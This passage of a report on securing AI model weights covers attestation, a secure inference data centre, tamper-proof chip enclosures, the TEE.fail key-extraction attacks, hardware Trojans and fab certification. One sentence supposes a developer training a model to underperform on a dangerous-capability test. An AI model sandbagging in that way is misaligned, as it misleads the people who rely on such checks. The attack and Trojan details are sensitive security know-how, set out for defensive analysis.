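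The public test suite has 91 checks at four levels: 32 at the first, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. All of them use synthetic evidence and certificates, and none verifies a GPU's signature. OPAQUE's demonstration for new users runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary process, with a placeholder instead of a real key.

Passing all 91 checks shows that the code follows the standard's rules, such as refusing a key when the evidence does not match. A developer still has to test the particular machine that will hold the weights.

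The broker also cannot tell whether a valid signature came from a chip or from someone who has stolen the chip's key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to published research on physical attacks. The problem is especially serious for this standard because the customer it guards against may own the server and could then open it in private.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

Another way to protect a model is to build a data centre that does much less. RAND's August 2026 report describes a "secure inference data centre", a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs finished models. RAND wants it to protect the weights, the algorithms and the users' data against the most capable states.

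The first element of the design is strict partitioning, which divides the system into separate parts so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others.

A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in one direction only. A common kind has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with nothing to send a signal back. An attacker who takes over the software cannot reverse the flow. Users have to send questions in and get answers out, so a site that relied on diodes would need a separate route for each. An intruder could not carry model weights out through the inbound route but might still try to hide them in the answers.

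The rules for exchanges between partitions therefore matter a great deal, and RAND calls for formal verification of them. This means proving mathematically that a protocol follows its specification in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases tried. The proof does not show that the specification was right or that a factory built the equipment as designed.

RAND applies the same discipline to the equipment, working from the concept down to the circuits and leaving out features the site does not need. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young had presented a similar design in March in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They listed the steps involved in running an AI data centre, removed as many as they could, and set rules for the rest. Their design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tightly restricted deliveries and very few people on site.

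Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". If they are right, this is a problem for the SL3 framework and the SL5 draft, which both add controls to an existing catalogue. But a general-purpose site can train new models and serve many customers, which their design cannot.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for most uses. Fixed software prevents attackers from getting in through updates, but any flaw remains until someone replaces the software under controlled conditions. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The intermittent, delay-tolerant service that Comer and Young describe would be difficult to use for emergency response.

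RAND says builders could start now because the design uses proven technologies, but the next steps it recommends are detailed design and prototypes. The claim therefore seems to be about the components, since nobody has yet shown that they work together at full scale. The site would also need guards and controlled entrances, like any other site, because the design includes restricted physical access.

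### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A longer-term proposal would build the protection into each AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls the mechanisms for doing this "flexHEGs". ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, sign statements about it and, if its owners chose, enforce rules. For example, it could encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure so that only certain other devices could decrypt them. The guarantee processors in a cluster could combine their records to confirm that a company had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing, without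 revealing the exact figure.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secrets inside, including the key that signs the statements. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Payment terminals already erase their keys in a similar way, but an AI accelerator needs far more power and cooling, which would make its enclosure harder to seal.

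The guarantee processor could also require regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and block the AI chip if one was missing. This would keep the protections current, but whoever controlled the updates could halt a data centre by withholding them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that control could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together. A buyer would need to know who controls the updates before relying on the chip.

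The proposal is mainly meant to let rival states check each other's promises about AI, which requires more than keeping weights secret. For example, a state might promise not to train a model with certain dangerous abilities. The guarantee processor could confirm a test result, but a developer might have trained the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues regard this as a very difficult open problem.

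They are confident that some version of flexHEGs is feasible, though early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules. In April 2025 they wrote that confidential computing did not yet work across several GPUs, but Nvidia's B300 systems now support it for groups of up to eight. Building the tamper-proof enclosure is a bigger task, because today's accelerators have little physical protection. The supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors would also need monitoring that satisfied every party, so flexHEGs would create a new demand for evidence about factories.

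### The physical attacks of 2025

The main objection to relying on attestation is that someone with access to a server can steal the keys that sign its reports. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. They report extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, which let them sign false reports that looked genuine (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*).

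Chuang and colleagues also used the attack to pass Nvidia's checks while running AI programs with no protection, by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newer server processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. They conclude that their results apply to nearly every server-based trusted execution environment on commercially available hardware.

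The equipment for the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000, so it seemed feasible only for well-funded laboratories. Chuang and colleagues believe that a computer hobbyist could do it with second-hand equipment. TEE.fail extends WireTap, an earlier attack by the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers. WireTap and Battering RAM, a related earlier attack disclosed by a separate group, both worked on servers with an older type of memory.

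The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. However, the weakness will last for years because current processors always produce the same encrypted result for the same data in the same memory location. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changing the CPU's encryption hardware, and Intel has indicated that it cannot fix existing processors through an update.

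Chip companies chose this weaker encryption because it can cover far more memory. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers had stronger memory protection but could encrypt only 512 megabytes, while the server version can encrypt a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much. AI models need the larger amount. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend towards protected environments that barely slow the computer down, even if they no longer resist physical attacks.

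The vendors reply that they never promised to stop physical attacks of this type. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change its position that these attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Nvidia's documentation also lists physical attacks as out of scope for its confidential computing.

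This reply reasonably describes what the companies sell. Server processors normally run in guarded buildings, and the companies rely on the operator to keep intruders away. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they do not have to trust the operator. Several of the services that Chuang and colleagues broke were blockchain projects that use it for this reason, and some of them accept any computer with a valid report, wherever it is.

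The danger to an AI company depends on who holds the server. In the company's own data centre, guards, escorts and cameras make it difficult for an attacker to reach a machine and work on it unnoticed. On a customer's premises, the customer controls the guards and cameras, so the company can't rely on them to stop the customer from tampering with the server.

Guarding the data centre is not enough if the key broker accepts reports from any genuine processor. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key elsewhere and use that key to request the weights. The broker can reduce this risk by accepting only processors on a list, and Chuang and colleagues suggest listing only those in physically secure locations. Someone must then verify that the locations are secure and that nobody tampered with the processors before they arrived.

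### Checking where a machine is

A standard attestation report identifies the processor and its software but not the building. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a remote customer cannot tell where a protected machine is, or whether someone is relaying its reports from elsewhere. It proposes linking the virtual machine's report to separate evidence about the physical server and the data centre that houses it.

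Network timing can show roughly where a machine is. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the machine a message and times the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the greatest possible distance between them as r = ½ρκc, where ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light and κ is the fraction of that speed at which the signal can travel. If the reply takes two milliseconds and the signal travels at two-thirds of the speed of light, the machine is within 200 kilometres of the landmark.

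The operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply shows that a machine is near the landmark, while a slow one proves very little. The method also needs a physical fingerprint of the GPU, because the operator could otherwise use a different GPU near the landmark to reply in its place.

Locating a chip to within 200 kilometres may be enough to check that it is in an approved country, but it does not identify the building or show whether anyone guards it. For that, *Proof of Cloud* relies on the data-centre company as a neutral third party, arguing that a cloud provider would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

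That is plausible for most customers' data but less so for the weights of a leading AI model, which could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a thief. A bribed technician does not bear the company's losses, and a government might force the company to cooperate. A site certificate could supply some of the missing evidence. Assessors could compare the list of approved processors with the machines in the racks, check who can open a server, and examine repair records.

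Attestation also depends on secure factories, because a copied root key or an altered chip could produce convincing false reports from the first day. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues combines the two kinds of protection by requiring accelerators to support remote attestation and to be kept in rooms that nobody may enter alone.

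## Whether a certified fab means a sound chip

A fab's certificate would be most useful to an AI company if it showed that nobody had tampered with the chips. Defenders of site certification argue that it nearly does, because altering a chip unnoticed is very difficult when staff handle masks in pairs, software logs every recipe change and the plant accounts for every wafer. Critics reply that this evidence is indirect, and that the only way to know what a fab has made is to open a finished chip and compare it with the design.

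Both sides worry about hardware Trojans, which are deliberate, hidden changes to a chip's circuit. A Trojan can change what a chip computes, make it less reliable or leak data, and no software update can remove it (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*).

### Which faults site controls can prevent

A fab's controls apply from when a design file arrives until the wafers leave. The table compares these controls with the method critics prefer, photographing the circuit and checking it against the layout.

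| Fault | Can the fab's controls prevent it? | Would comparing the chip with its layout reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen wafers or masks | Largely, through counts and supervised scrapping | No |
| A swapped or altered mask | Largely, through unique IDs, sealed boxes and two-person handling | Usually, if the change is visible |
| A layout file altered in transit or at the fab | Largely, through signatures and access logs | Usually, though some changes are invisible |
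| An unauthorised process change | Partly, through control of recipes and machines | Sometimes; a change in the silicon's doping may leave no visible trace |
| A flaw or malicious logic in the design | No | No, because the layout contains it too |
| A hidden function in a purchased design block | No | No, for the same reason |
| Firmware altered after manufacture | No | No |

Neither method detects a malicious function that was already in the design. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design contains nothing malicious, and they exclude disloyal designers, compromised design software and malicious blocks from outside vendors.

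The defenders' argument also depends on how many people an attacker needs. According to Dorschel and colleagues, one person with access to the files could swap a few of the circuit's building blocks, and normal production would carry the change through to the wafers. Signatures and access logs should stop that person if they cover every copy of the layout. They offer much less protection against an attack by the fab's management, which runs the controls. Dorschel and colleagues see no practical defence against an attacker with unlimited control of production.

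### How the United States accredits trusted suppliers

The US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has relied on controlled production for two decades. Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) dates the Trusted Foundry Program to 2004, when the department set it up with the National Security Agency (NSA). The department eventually signed a ten-year contract that made IBM its only provider of secure chip manufacturing. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, the department later added suppliers through an accreditation process that includes security clearances for buildings and staff.

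The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), part of the department, runs the programme. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained "by assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a critical chip. Accredited suppliers are supposed to keep a chain of custody, prevent tampering and reverse engineering, and face no reasonable threat of supply disruption. DMEA accredits services from design and mask making to packaging and test. The defence industry association NDIA (2023) counted 83 accredited suppliers in September 2023, including 16 foundries.

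DMEA accreditation and site certification both assess how a company works without examining individual chips. DMEA, the American accreditor, is stricter about staff, who need clearances, and it reviews each accreditation every year. It also considers continuity of supply, which BSI's certificates do not cover.

GlobalFoundries, whose Dresden plant BSI certified, is one of the main suppliers. Defense and Munitions' *US government awards GlobalFoundries new $3 billion, 10-year contract* reports that the contract was the third of its kind and that the company holds "Trusted Category 1A" accreditation, the highest level.

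### Why the department turned to measured assurance

The Department of Defense needs far more kinds of chip than accredited suppliers can make. A large majority of the chips in its systems are ordinary commercial products, according to its *DoD releases findings from independent panel review of Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. The department therefore began to develop "quantifiable assurance", which relies on measurements and other data about a part instead of the trustworthiness of its maker.

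The main attraction of quantifiable assurance is access to high-volume commercial fabs. The Department of Defense's *MQA Report*, by an independent panel of 27 experts, explains that a chip could go through one without classified facilities or cleared staff. According to MeriTalk, a government technology publication, the panel advised spending more on quantifiable assurance, which addresses the riskiest stages of a chip's life, and less on trusted foundries, which partly address the least risky ones.

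According to Breaking Defense, the panel contrasted the trusted-foundry approach, which centres on people and covers only fabrication, with quantifiable assurance, which centres on data and covers the whole life cycle. The fabrication-only description is a little unfair to DMEA, which also accredits design and test services, but it fits a BSI certificate for a wafer fab, such as the one for Dresden, which covers only manufacture.

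The panel found that both approaches can reduce the risks of commercial supply and that the department needs a combination of the two. It did not recommend abandoning accreditation. It also criticised the lack of a strategy for quantifiable assurance, since the department had not worked out which data it needed, how long they would take to collect or what they would cost.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) examined whether the department had prepared for the transition. In a letter to the Inspector General, the department argued that it could not plan a transition until someone had proved that the new method protects chips at least as well as a trusted foundry does. The panel regarded such a proof as a fundamental challenge because the approaches are so different. Comparing them would require a measure of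 how much tampering trusted foundries prevent. The absence of known Trojans is not such a measure, because the foundries may have prevented every attempt, nobody may have tried, or nobody may have looked closely enough.

### Where US policy stands in 2026

The Department of Defense now uses both methods but prefers accredited suppliers for custom chips. Its *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires custom chips for its critical systems to come from suppliers that DMEA has accredited. If none is available, the head of the military service or agency concerned can approve another supplier after considering the risks.

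The Department of Defense's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) lets the services and agencies meet their general chip needs through accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" or another approved method based on risk. Evidence-based assurance treats accreditation as one piece of evidence, alongside test results, the chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits and the handling of purchased design blocks.

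The 2025 instruction also defines a trusted supplier and a trusted chip differently. A supplier qualifies through the integrity of its people and processes. A chip must work as intended and contain no exploitable weakness, whether introduced deliberately or by accident, at any point in its life. A trusted supplier could therefore ship a chip that doesn't qualify as trusted, for instance because the customer's design contained a flaw.

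On 25 August 2026, the NSA published two reports on threats to custom chips. They build on its *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), which introduced levels of assurance for these chips. One report catalogues 18 categories of compromise, and the other is the first of three planned guides, one for each level (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats*). Several categories cover compromises that occur outside any fab, including those of design requirements, design software and purchased design blocks, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

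According to a summary by Rambus, which sells security technology for chips, the first guide applies where a chip's failure would meaningfully weaken a government capability but leave essential ones working. Programmes must still use accredited suppliers unless they obtain a waiver, and should carry out extra validation unless accredited suppliers handle all development and manufacture. The NSA rates threats by the access, technology and investment an attack needs, the value of its effect, and how precisely an attacker could aim it.

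Little of this applies to AI accelerators. The accreditation rule is for custom chips, so it would not normally cover a Blackwell processor, which Nvidia sells to any data centre. The new guide mainly covers single-die packages. Multi-chip modules, 3D packaging and firmware are outside its main scope, so it is a poor fit for a multi-chip package like Blackwell's.

### What inspectors found in four chips

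The critics' case depends on whether inspection can find a Trojan. In a 2023 study, *Red team vs. blue team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four chips made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre process nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations with finer features.

Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate and had the original files. The team could not alter finished chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos instead edited the design files after the chips were made, creating small differences between the files and the chips. His colleagues then searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

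The researchers removed material from the chips with chemicals and mechanical tools, then took several thousand electron-microscope images of the lowest layers. An algorithm matched the images with the layout one standard cell at a time. Each chip contained a great many of these cells, which are ready-made blocks that perform simple logical operations. At 28 nanometres, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells.

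The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues later tested a new method on the same images and published results for the 24 changes, six on each chip, that replaced one standard cell with another.

| Process node | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found by the 2026 method | False alarms with the 2026 method |
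|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The two accounts agree on the misses, and the table's false alarms from 2023 add up to 496, close to the university's figure. The overall detection rate was 92.5%, but the rate for cell swaps on the newest chip was only 50%. On that chip, the algorithm flagged 346 cells, and an analyst would have had to rule out 343 unaltered cells to find three real changes.

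The newer method found every swap but raised far more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright specks in the images looked like parts of the circuit. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using both methods together because they fail for different reasons.

### Cells that look the same and do opposite things

A careful attacker would not have chosen the swaps in the 2023 test, so Dorschel and colleagues looked for pairs of cells that look alike but do different things. Their method records the positions of each cell's vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. It combines up to 50 examples of each cell type to reduce noise.

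The similarity of two cells, A and B, is then the share of via positions that they have in common:

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If 12 of 16 positions match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the method cannot tell the cells apart, however good the image. The average pair scored between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs scored 1 on the 28-nanometre chip, one on each of the 90- and 40-nanometre chips, and none on the 65-nanometre chip.

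Most look-alike pairs have opposite functions. For example, a buffer passes a signal on unchanged and an inverter flips it, so swapping them can turn a "no" into a "yes". Dorschel and colleagues used this to design a Trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. With two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, the circuit that checks whether a program may use protected functions always allowed access. They tested the design only in simulation.

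This Trojan is hard to find with a microscope but easier to notice in use, because any program that tried a forbidden action would succeed and expose it. A Trojan that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would be harder to notice in use, but it would need many more swaps, which would give inspectors more to find.

Designers can defend against this, but only before they send the layout to the fab. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded the nine cell types in the indistinguishable pairs from the 28-nanometre design, the chip's area increased by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell in the design.

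They also rank the defences for high-assurance chips, and put procedural controls first: authenticated design files, strict access controls and traceable change logs. These are the kinds of measures a fab's certificate covers. Checking the cell library and routine electrical testing are also cheap, while microscope inspection costs much more but checks directly for swapped cells. The ranking supports the defenders' view that buyers should start with procedural controls, and also the critics' view that a careful buyer should go further.

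### Inspecting an accelerator with stacked memory

A leading accelerator would be much harder to examine than any of these four chips. Its process is several generations newer than 28 nanometres, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even more alike as features shrink. They base this on only one 28-nanometre library, though, and another manufacturer's cells might be easier to tell apart.

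The 2023 method also raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. At that rate, a die with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. A cleaner laboratory and better software would reduce this number, but it would have to fall a great deal before inspectors could practically check every alarm.

Memory stacks are also hard to check this way, because the method compares standard cells with a layout and much of a memory chip consists of repeated storage cells. An inspector would also have to separate the chips in each stack and obtain their layouts, which the accelerator's designer may not have and the memory maker may not want to share. Even if every die passed, someone would still have to check the connections between the dies and the slab beneath them.

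Microscope inspection normally destroys the chip. X-ray methods can avoid this, but those with enough resolution currently need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Inspectors therefore check only a sample of chips, and the sample size they need depends on the attack. If someone alters a mask, every chip printed from it carries the change, so one chip is enough if the inspector can recognise the change. If someone alters only a share p of the chips, a random sample of n misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of chips are altered, a sample of ten would miss them all about 90% of the time, and an inspector would need to sample 299 for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

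Site controls can make sampling more effective. If inspectors can trust a certified fab's record of the machines and recipes used for each lot, they can take a chip from each combination instead of choosing chips at random.

### The missing product evaluation

Under the Common Criteria, a product has always needed its own examination, even when it comes from a certified site. BSI meant the site certificate to be used in a later product evaluation, in which evaluators study the design and mount attacks on samples.

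This division of labour resolves much of the dispute. Evaluators can find a design flaw that neither the fab's guards nor a comparison with the layout would reveal. But they examine only a few samples, and the fab may make millions of chips. Evidence about the site gives the buyer reason to believe that later chips match those samples. If an accelerator comes from a certified fab but has had no product evaluation, the buyer has evidence that the fab copied the design carefully, but not that the design was sound.

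It is unconfirmed whether any AI accelerator, or the security processor inside one, has passed a Common Criteria product evaluation. A vendor that claims such an evaluation should be able to provide the certificate number and security target, and the buyer should check which component the certificate covers. For example, an AI server could contain Infineon's certified trusted platform module, but the module's certificate would provide no assurance about the server's accelerator.

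The security processor would be more practical to evaluate than the whole accelerator. It is a much smaller circuit, and it typically holds secret keys and checks firmware when the chip starts. An evaluation could cover the start-up code and the rules for accepting updates, which site certification leaves out. It would not show that the rest of the chip was free of Trojans, and a later firmware version might need a new assessment.

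Such an evaluation would also give outsiders some evidence about designs they cannot inspect. IAPS notes that independent researchers struggle to study AI hardware because the designs are proprietary. A vendor could show its design to a licensed laboratory in confidence and publish only the result.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

A fair test of the defenders' claim would be to attack a certified fab with its management's permission. Testers could submit an altered layout file, swap a mask and change a recipe, without warning the staff who run the controls. Repeating the test at a comparable fab without a certificate would show how much difference certification makes. The customer would have to scrap any affected wafers, which is expensive at a leading fab, but testers could stop most attempts before production.

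A harder version of the 2023 study should test inspection on a leading-edge processor with its memory attached. An informed opponent should choose the changes, including swaps between cells that look alike, and the inspectors should report misses, false alarms and cost for each part of the package. It would also help to include some altered layouts with no matching original, because a real inspector may not know whether the design file can be trusted.

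The Defense Department could inspect chips from accredited and ordinary commercial suppliers and publish the rates of unexplained differences. Deliberate tampering is probably too rare for this comparison to find many cases, so the planted changes would be more informative. If a certified fab caught nearly all of them, a buyer could reasonably inspect only a few chips from each production route. If many got through, the buyer would need much more inspection. Inspectors cannot yet read some parts reliably, such as stacked memory, and for those the buyer would then have to accept the risk or choose another supplier.

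## Whether results carry over between sites and schemes

Even good evidence about one fab covers only part of an accelerator's production. A buyer who wants assurance about the whole process has to combine findings that different laboratories made at different times, often for other products.

An evaluator can reuse findings by joining several sites into one production chain, applying a site's findings to a new product, or accepting findings made under another country's or industry's scheme. The Common Criteria guidance has detailed rules for the first two, but acceptance between schemes is much less formal.

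### How evaluators splice sites together

BSI calls splicing the "most crucial point" of site certification, because two plants that each passed may still have procedures that don't match. For example, a fab might seal its wafer boxes and rely on the next plant to check the seals, while that plant only counts the boxes.

Splicing involves five main tasks:

1. The company responsible for the product (for an accelerator, the chip designer) describes the whole chain and which site carries out each phase.
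2. The evaluator checks that each site's certificate is still valid and covers the work and ALC requirements that the product needs.
3. The evaluator examines any part of the chain that no valid certificate covers.
4. The evaluator confirms that each site assumed attackers at least as capable as those the product has to resist.
5. The evaluator checks that the phases fit together and don't contradict each other.

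The last task uses ALC_LCD, the life-cycle requirement. For a single site's certificate, it covers the phases inside that site, but in splicing the evaluator examines the connections between sites. The evidence comes partly from the Site Security Targets (SSTs), which should each explain what the site needs from the rest of the chain and what it supplies, including how it protects items in transit and what it expects of the site at the other end. An operator can leave its internal procedures out of the SST, but BSI warns that one with too little detail will fail later evaluations because nobody will be able to tell what the site does.

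The rule on attack potential prevents a plant from being easier to attack than the chips it makes. Without it, a chip might resist a skilled attacker in the laboratory, but the same attacker could steal its design or keys from a plant protected only against amateurs.

A site without a certificate can still be part of the chain. The evaluator can examine it as part of the product's evaluation, but the site gets no certificate, so that work cannot support a claim in another product's evaluation. Alternatively, the site can apply for its own certificate, or the designer can have the entire chain certified as one larger site. In one of BSI's examples, a company does not want its delivery site certified, but the site must still have change control and security measures that do not conflict with the other sites' arrangements.

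BSI allows only a re-evaluation once a certificate has expired, so the evaluator treats an expired certificate much like a missing one. A valid certificate can also be too narrow, as in BSI's example of a test site that met the life-cycle requirements for EAL3 and now has to meet those for EAL4. The evaluator reuses the earlier results and examines the stricter change-control requirements, and the site gets a broader certificate.

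Some requirements can be fully assessed only across the whole chain of sites. One site may learn of a security flaw, another may correct it and a third may inform customers. Each site can claim its part of ALC_FLR, the flaw-handling requirement, but the evaluator has to confirm during splicing that the parts form a complete process.

### What the product evaluation adds

The evaluator then brings the chain into the product's evaluation, a step BSI calls site certificate integration. The product's target assurance level determines which ALC requirements it must meet, and the designer lists them in the product's security target. If valid certificates and the splicing results cover them all, the evaluator has no further work on the life cycle. If ALC_LCD is missing, the evaluator assesses it at this step. The combined chain does not need its own certificate.

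A product can still fail a requirement that the site evaluation appeared to settle. Site evaluators check only whether there is a procedure for listing every component and tool. The product's evaluators check the actual list, and BSI treats a missing item as a failure. Evaluators also need to see at least part of the design to check the requirement for development tools, and the design may not exist when the site is evaluated.

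### An accelerator made at six sites

Suppose a designer wants an accelerator evaluated against attackers with moderate attack potential, on the Common Criteria scale of basic, enhanced-basic, moderate and high. In this invented example, five of the six sites have valid certificates, but the evaluator can accept only four of those certificates as they stand.

| Site | Work | Certificate | Attack potential assumed | Result |
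|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design office | Circuit and layout | Valid | High | Accepted |
| Mask shop | Photomasks | Valid | High | Accepted |
| Wafer fab | Processor dies | Valid | High | Accepted |
| Memory plant | Memory stacks | None | Not stated | Needs evaluation |
| Packaging plant | Joining dies and memory | Valid | Moderate | Accepted |
| Test site | Final test and key loading | Valid | Enhanced-basic | Too low |

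The high ratings elsewhere do not make up for the test site's lower rating. The designer could have the site evaluated against stronger attackers, which might require better locks, staff checks or network controls. It could instead move the work to another plant. It could also lower the product's own claim to enhanced-basic, but the certificate would then give every buyer less assurance.

The memory plant belongs to another company. The designer could ask it to admit the product's evaluators, but a site certificate would make more sense for a plant that supplies several competing designers. If the memory maker refuses both, the designer might propose treating the stacks as purchased parts that the packaging plant inspects on arrival. The packaging plant's SST would have to cover that inspection, and the evaluator would have to decide whether the inspection could detect an altered stack.

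After solving both problems, the evaluator still has to check the hand-overs between sites. If the dies are made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan, the two SSTs should be consistent about who protects the dies in the air and who investigates if a box goes missing. If each SST covers only its own site, both sites could be certified with the journey between them uncovered.

### How often all six certificates are valid

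Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a valid certificate 95% of the time and that lapses are independent. The chance that all six are valid on a given day is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

The chain would therefore have at least one lapsed certificate about 26% of the time. With 12 sites, all the certificates would be valid only about 54% of the time. For all the certificates in a chain of six to be valid 95% of the time, each site would have to keep its own valid about 99.1% of the time.

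UMC's 19-day gap in early 2025 is a rough guide to real lapses in certification. Its headquarters and Fab 12A were certified about 97.8% of the time between November 2022 and March 2025. If six sites had the same record and their lapses were independent, all six would be certified at once about 87% of the time.

Real lapses are probably not independent. A company may renew several plants together, or a new edition of the standard may delay many evaluations at once. When lapses coincide, the chain has a gap less of the time, but more sites need attention at the same moment.

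A buyer would need the dates of manufacture from several companies to check the certificates against them, and some companies may regard those dates as confidential. Memory stacks may also have been stored in a warehouse for months before packaging.

### From one product to the next

BSI designed site certificates to be independent of any particular product, so findings should carry over easily when a plant makes another chip of the same type in the same way. Under the life-cycle requirement, the operator classifies the products it expects to handle by type and explains how it will define a life cycle for each type. It can also justify several combinations of security measures, and a later product can use any combination the evaluators accepted.

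This matters for a fab that makes both security chips and AI accelerators. The security chips might follow a route with two-person handling and a count of every rejected die, while ordinary products use the same machines under looser rules. If the evaluators accepted only the stricter route, the certificate would be weak evidence that an accelerator on the ordinary route was made securely.

Delivery arrangements may not carry over either. BSI's guidance asks for procedures that suit the product's needs for integrity, secrecy and availability, and shipping a rack of AI servers presents very different problems from shipping a small card chip.

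### Why other countries do not have to accept a site certificate

Certification bodies around the world recognise each other's product certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, within limits on the assurance level. The arrangement does not automatically cover site certificates. According to the foreword to BSI's 2007 document, guidance of this kind covers areas where mutual recognition is not required, while certificates based on the arrangement's mandatory documents qualify for recognition.

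According to BSI, the arrangements still support using site results in a product evaluation, and the body assessing that use decides case by case whether to accept them. BSI therefore decides for products in its own scheme, and ANSSI for products in France. BSI's *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)* lists separate rules for certifying sites (AIS 47) and for reusing evaluation results (AIS 38). A fab in Taiwan can offer its German certificate to a French certifier as strong evidence, but the certifier doesn't have to accept it.

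TrustCB, a certification body based in the Netherlands, publishes its own criteria, which show what such a decision can involve. Anyone who wants it to reuse another body's work has to propose this in the evaluation plan submitted with the application. TrustCB then considers:

- whether the earlier work used the same or a compatible method, and whether its validity dates run past the expected date of TrustCB's own decision;
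- whether the other body was accredited for this work when it issued the report and still is;
- whether the other body is recognised and active in the relevant technical field.

Site certificates that are all valid when an evaluation starts can still expire before the decision. Suppose an evaluation takes nine months and relies on six site certificates, each valid for 24 months, with expiry dates spread evenly and independently. Each certificate has a 15 in 24 chance of lasting until the decision, so the chance that all six do is about 6%. The designer should expect at least one renewal during the evaluation.

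A new certifier of AI data centres would struggle to meet TrustCB's condition about technical standing. TrustCB's examples of such standing include long participation in the smart-card industry's working groups, and for site audits it names ANSSI, BSI and Spain's CCN as established bodies. A new organisation might understand AI clusters better than these bodies and still lack that record. TrustCB may also ask for assurance that the other body had no involvement that would undermine its credibility.

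ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for certification bodies, requires a certifier that relies on earlier evaluation results to take responsibility for them. According to ANAB, a US accreditation body, this requirement applies only where the scheme makes the certifier responsible for the evaluation. It does not apply where the scheme places the evaluation before the application for certification, so a buyer cannot assume that every certifier has vetted the earlier results.

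### What EUCC changes

According to TrustCB's *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?*, the Dutch, French, German and Spanish certification bodies have accepted each other's site audit reports for more than a decade under a working agreement. They needed this agreement because site certification was never formally part of SOG-IS, the European recognition agreement for security certificates.

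EUCC has replaced those national arrangements for product certificates, but the regulation behind it does not define a site certificate either. Some chip companies feared that the informal agreement would end. TrustCB, which sells site certification and so has an interest in reassuring them, says it has discussed the matter with the main national bodies and that the agreement will continue. A 2026 certificate from Germany's BSI for GlobalFoundries' Dresden plant gives some independent support, since it cites both the 2007 guidance and EUCC procedures. The certificate shows that BSI still certifies sites under the new rules, but not that other bodies have to accept the results.

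EUCC also affects who can do the work. According to a slide by Porres (2024) in *Practical aspects on the implementation of the EUCC State-of-the-Art documents*, laboratories and certifiers need accreditation for the scheme's "substantial" level, and for "high" they also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority. A certifier that wants its site findings used in high-assurance products would probably need both.

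Recognition outside the EU is less settled. The trade association Eurosmart, in *European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), state-of-the-art documents*, welcomes the effort to update the scheme but says effective international recognition needs further attention. That matters for accelerators because most of their designers are American and much of their production is in Asia.

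### The report that passes between laboratories

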